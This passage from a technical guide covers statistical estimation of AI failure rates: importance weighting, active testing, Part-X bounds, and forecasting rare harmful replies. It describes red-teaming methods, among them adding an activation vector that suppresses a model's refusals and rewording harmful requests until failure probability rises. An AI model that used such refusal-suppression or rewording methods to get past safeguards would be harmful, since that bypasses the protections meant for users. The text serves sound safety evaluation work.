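To correct the inflated failure rate of a guided search, importance sampling gives each test a weight,

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the input in real use and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the search chose it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failing tests, divided by the number of tests.

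Suppose a pool holds 1,000 prompts, all equally common in real use, and a surrogate marks 100 of them as risky. The tester runs 50 of the marked prompts and 50 of the others.

| | Risky prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 100 | 900 |
| Prompts that fail | 20 | 18 |
| Tests | 50 | 50 |
| Failures found, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Weight of each test | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The raw failure rate is 11/100 = 11%. The weighted rate is (10 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 100 = 3.8%, which matches the true rate of 38 failures in 1,000 prompts.

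The guided tests found almost three times as many failures as random ones would have, but they estimate the failure rate no more precisely, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the single failure among the other prompts, which makes up almost half of the estimate. If that group had yielded two failures, the estimate would rise to 5.6%. To estimate the rate as precisely as possible, a tester would give the risky group about 24 of the 100 tests, but the standard error would fall only to about 1.7 points.

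The same weights apply to a judge's mistakes. One false alarm among the other prompts adds 1.8 points to the estimate, nine times as much as one among the risky prompts.

The correction also requires that every input that could fail has some chance of being selected. Many searches always test the candidate with the highest acquisition value, so every other candidate has zero probability of selection, and weighting can't account for the failures among them. A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate as well as find failures has to draw tests at random, with higher probabilities for promising candidates, and record those probabilities during the search.

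### Active testing of language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights to estimate how well a language model classifies text. Correct answers are scarce in this setting because a person has to supply them. The surrogate is a second language model, given a few labelled examples in its prompt. It predicts the answers to all the questions once and is never updated. The tester then draws questions at random, favouring those on which the surrogate predicts the target model will do badly.

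Because the tester never asks the same question twice, the weights need a small adjustment. With *N* questions in the pool and *M* tests in total, the weight of test number *m* is

*v*<sub>*m*</sub> = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × ( 1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*<sub>*m*</sub>) − 1 ),

where *q*<sub>*m*</sub> is the probability with which the tester drew that question. If all the remaining questions are equally likely, the weight is 1 and the estimate is a plain average.

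With Llama 2 models as targets and up to 400 labels, the method reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. Berrada and colleagues measure squared error, which for random selection halves when the number of labels doubles, so random selection would need about 47% more labels to match that reduction. This difference in labels is useful, though far smaller than what guided search can achieve when the aim is only to find failures.

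The surrogate could be much smaller than the target. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 4B both worked well for choosing tests for Llama 2 70B. In another experiment, the tester chose the questions on which the surrogate was unsure, without needing the target's predictions in advance. This version is most useful when running the target is the main cost.

They also tried averaging the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool, which is close to how ProEval estimates performance. With a fixed surrogate, this usually did worse than weighting. An inaccurate surrogate adds noise to a weighted estimate but biases an average of predictions.

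Active testing failed in one case, when the 70B model with examples in its prompt was both surrogate and target on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 sentences with the largest target losses had the wrong label, as did 67% of the 136 with the largest losses. The pool held 10,000 sentences, so a very small share of bad labels was enough to spoil the estimate. Removing all 136 sentences solved the problem.

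The likely cause is that the surrogate and the target agreed on the correct labels for the mislabelled sentences. The surrogate therefore predicted small losses on these sentences and rarely chose them, so when one was chosen, its huge loss was multiplied by a large weight. The weaker 7B surrogate did not have this problem. Removing the worst sentences is risky outside an experiment, because a quarter to a third of them were real mistakes by the model, and dropping those makes the model look better than it is.

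A tester normally runs such a search only once, so can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues estimate this variation by resampling the weighted losses from the single run. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were at least 100 labels.

### Reading the rate off the surrogate

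*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* shows that the failure rate in a guided search can be far higher than the rate in real use. It tests a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, varying the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 guided runs, or 57%. Its estimated failure rate in real use is 0.58%, so the same number of random runs would have found about six misses.

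Each round of the search tests one input where the Gaussian process is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one in the predicted failing region. All three rules for choosing inputs favour those that are likely in real use, although for the first two this preference fades as the search goes on. The next table compares the rules on a toy problem with two square failing regions, using 90 runs for each.

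| Rule | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertain inputs | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample the predicted failing region | 71% | 22% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a poor estimate, and exploration gave a good one but found few failures. Using all three kept the estimate accurate and found about seven times as many failures as exploration alone.

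For a system that always responds the same way to an input, the method uses the surrogate's predictions instead of weighting the test results. It runs the surrogate at each point of a 500 by 500 grid and adds up the points predicted to fail, weighted by how likely each is in real use. This is practical with two input variables but not with ten, where such a grid would have about 10<sup>27</sup> points. For systems with random behaviour, the method still weights the observed results.

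The 0.58% failure rate also depends on the experiment's assumption that approach angles are normally distributed around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If real approaches vary more, the failure rate will be different, and more tests of the network won't reveal this. A chatbot's developer can estimate the equivalent distribution from logs of real conversations, but an outside tester usually has to guess it.

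### Part-X's guarantees

Part-X puts 95% confidence bounds on the share of the input space that fails. It divides the space into regions, fits a Gaussian process in each, and keeps dividing the regions it can't yet classify as passing or failing. Khandait and colleagues published its bounds for the 2025 competition but declined to analyse them in depth. Random testing provides a check on the bounds, since a requirement that takes an average of 74 random simulations to break must fail on about one input in 74. The next table compares the bounds with random testing results for four requirements with fixed input shapes.

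| Requirement | Part-X's lower bound | Part-X's upper bound | Rate implied by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT52 | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| AT54 | 0 | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| AT6b | 3.4% | 19.7% | 0.2% |
| CC1 | 28.3% | 88.6% | 6.1% |

Only the bounds for AT54 contain the rate from random testing. On AT52 the upper bound is zero, although Part-X found violations of the requirement in all ten attempts. On AT6b the lower bound is 16 times too high.

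With free input shapes, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero for AT51, CC4, the steam condenser and the fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system. FReaK found failures in all four on every attempt.

Part-X computes its bounds from the Gaussian processes' predictions, so their accuracy depends on how well those processes fit the score. AT51 and AT52 have the plateaus described earlier, and a Gaussian process fitted to the same positive score everywhere will predict with high confidence that no lower score exists. Dividing the space into regions helps Part-X cope with jumps in the score, but samples within a plateau still give no information about where lower scores might be. A tester who read "95% confidence" as a statement about the car, rather than about the fitted models, would have declared several faulty systems safe.

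### Rare replies to a single prompt

A chatbot's failures can also be rare because a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, and gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 replies per request.

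Sampling 10,000 replies per prompt takes too much compute for most purposes, so they apply importance sampling to the replies. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that suppresses refusals. They then sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful and their average weight is 0.0004. The original model's estimated failure probability is then 250 × 0.0004 / 500 = 0.02%. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have had only about a 10% chance of containing any failures.

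The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, and its probabilities shouldn't be too different from the original's, or a few replies with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' predictions, or switch back to the original after the first part of the reply. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which most outside testers don't have.

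Some of the reported probabilities are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check with ten thousand ordinary samples. The comparison also left out requests for which those samples contained no failure.

Some of the 74% may also be false alarms by the judge, which add up over 10,000 samples. A measured failure rate well below the judge's false-alarm rate means little until a person has read the flagged replies.

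Dorman and colleagues use a method from statistical physics that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It starts from an ordinary reply, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours replies with more of the rare property. After many steps, the replies are far from typical, and the method reweights them to recover their original probabilities.

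The method was tested on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, with the aim of finding text that is unusually hard to read. Using about 400 million generated tokens, roughly as many as plain sampling used, it could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. The error analysis suggests that the smallest estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

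The hardest text to read consisted of strings of one repeated syllable. The training data contained no such text, but the model gave it a fairly high probability. A formula measures readability, and its value varies smoothly from reply to reply, so hard-to-read text was an easier target than a harmful answer.

Liu, Didier and colleagues also sample only from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). As the replies grow, their method repeatedly shifts sampling towards the partial replies that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

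These methods could help with the cold start. If plain sampling gives only refusals, every prompt has the same result, so a surrogate can't learn which prompts are more likely to cause failures. It could learn this from estimated failure probabilities, such as 10<sup>−7</sup> for one prompt and 10<sup>−3</sup> for another. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to guide searches in this way.

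Their own results show how hard that may be. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. On Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, while its worst rewording had a probability of 19%. A surrogate that uses only embeddings could hardly distinguish the original request from that rewording.

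### Forecasting from the worst few prompts

A developer may want to know how a model will behave when users send many more prompts than anyone could test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a random sample of prompts. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the sample gets larger.

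Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>,

and fits *C* and *k* to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches 10<sup>−8</sup> and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved while *n* grew tenfold. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10<sup>−2</sup>, and one in 100,000 will reach 10<sup>−1</sup>. The tester can therefore forecast a serious failure from a sample in which no reply was ever harmful.

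Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask how to make dangerous substances, with 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would output one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

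Over all sample sizes, that share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts that missed must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

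A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

The main assumption is that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the sample. People who attack a model change their prompts when the first ones fail, so the forecast may be far too low for them. Also, the largest extrapolation in the experiments was about a thousandfold, while a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts.

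For the same reason, the ten worst prompts from a guided search can't replace the ten worst from a random sample. The search selects extreme prompts, but the curve would be fitted as if they had been drawn at random. A surrogate can still help testers choose which prompts in the random sample to collect more replies for, since only the highest probabilities enter the forecast. Jones and colleagues propose a simple version of this, in which the tester stops sampling replies to prompts whose probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest.

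### When a search finds nothing

If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, *n* independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. After 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

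Three hundred guided tests without a failure don't establish the same bound as 300 random ones. If the search favours failing inputs, the evidence is stronger. For example, if guided tests are at least 2.5 times as likely to fail as random ones, the bound would be 0.4% instead of 1%. But if the surrogate has learned the wrong pattern, the search may have run all 300 tests on inputs that never fail.

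A search that finds no failures can be misleading about how often a system fails. When the language model proposed inputs for the magnet controller, nine of its ten attempts found no violation of the requirement NN. If those nine attempts each used their full 100 simulations, the controller passed 900 tests. Had those tests been random, 900 passes would put an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. But random testing violated the same requirement about once in 39 simulations, or 2.6% of the time.

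The missing assumption is therefore the lift, which can't be measured from a search that finds no failures. A tester can measure it elsewhere, by running the same search on an earlier version of the system with known failures, or on a copy deliberately trained to misbehave, as in AuditBench. This shows that the search can find failures of that kind, but the remaining failures may be of a different kind.

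Random tests made during the search can still bound the failure rate. If the first 200 of 1,000 tests were random and all passed, they bound the rate at about 1.5%, whichever tests the surrogate chose afterwards. Making every tenth test random also gives a bound, but a weaker one because fewer tests are random. In a search of 300 tests, the 30 random ones bound the rate only at 9.5% if they all pass.

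Even with purely random tests, the bound applies only to the collection from which the tester drew the prompts, which may differ from what users send. It also covers only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge catches half of all failures, the bound doubles to 2%.

When each prompt is tested with one reply, the bound applies to the average failure rate and is little help in estimating how many prompts can fail. If half of all prompts each failed in 1% of replies and the rest never failed, 300 tests would still find no failures 22% of the time.

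Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can also miss common ones because it covered the wrong kind of input. A developer who has the resources for both should keep a random sample to estimate the failure rate and use guided search to find failures to fix.

A reader can judge a guided search, empty or not, only if the report on it states:

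- the requirement, the version and settings of the system, and the number of replies sampled per prompt
- where the candidate inputs came from and how they compare with real use
- how many tests were random, how the search chose the others, and with what probabilities if the report gives a failure rate
- every run of the system, including those used to collect starting examples or tune the search
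- how often the judge was right on replies from this search, according to people who read a sample of both flagged and passed replies
- how many distinct failures the search found, and how many of them recurred when someone ran them again
- the lift over random testing, and the system on which the tester measured it
- for an empty search, the bound from the random tests alone, followed by any stronger bound and the assumption behind it.
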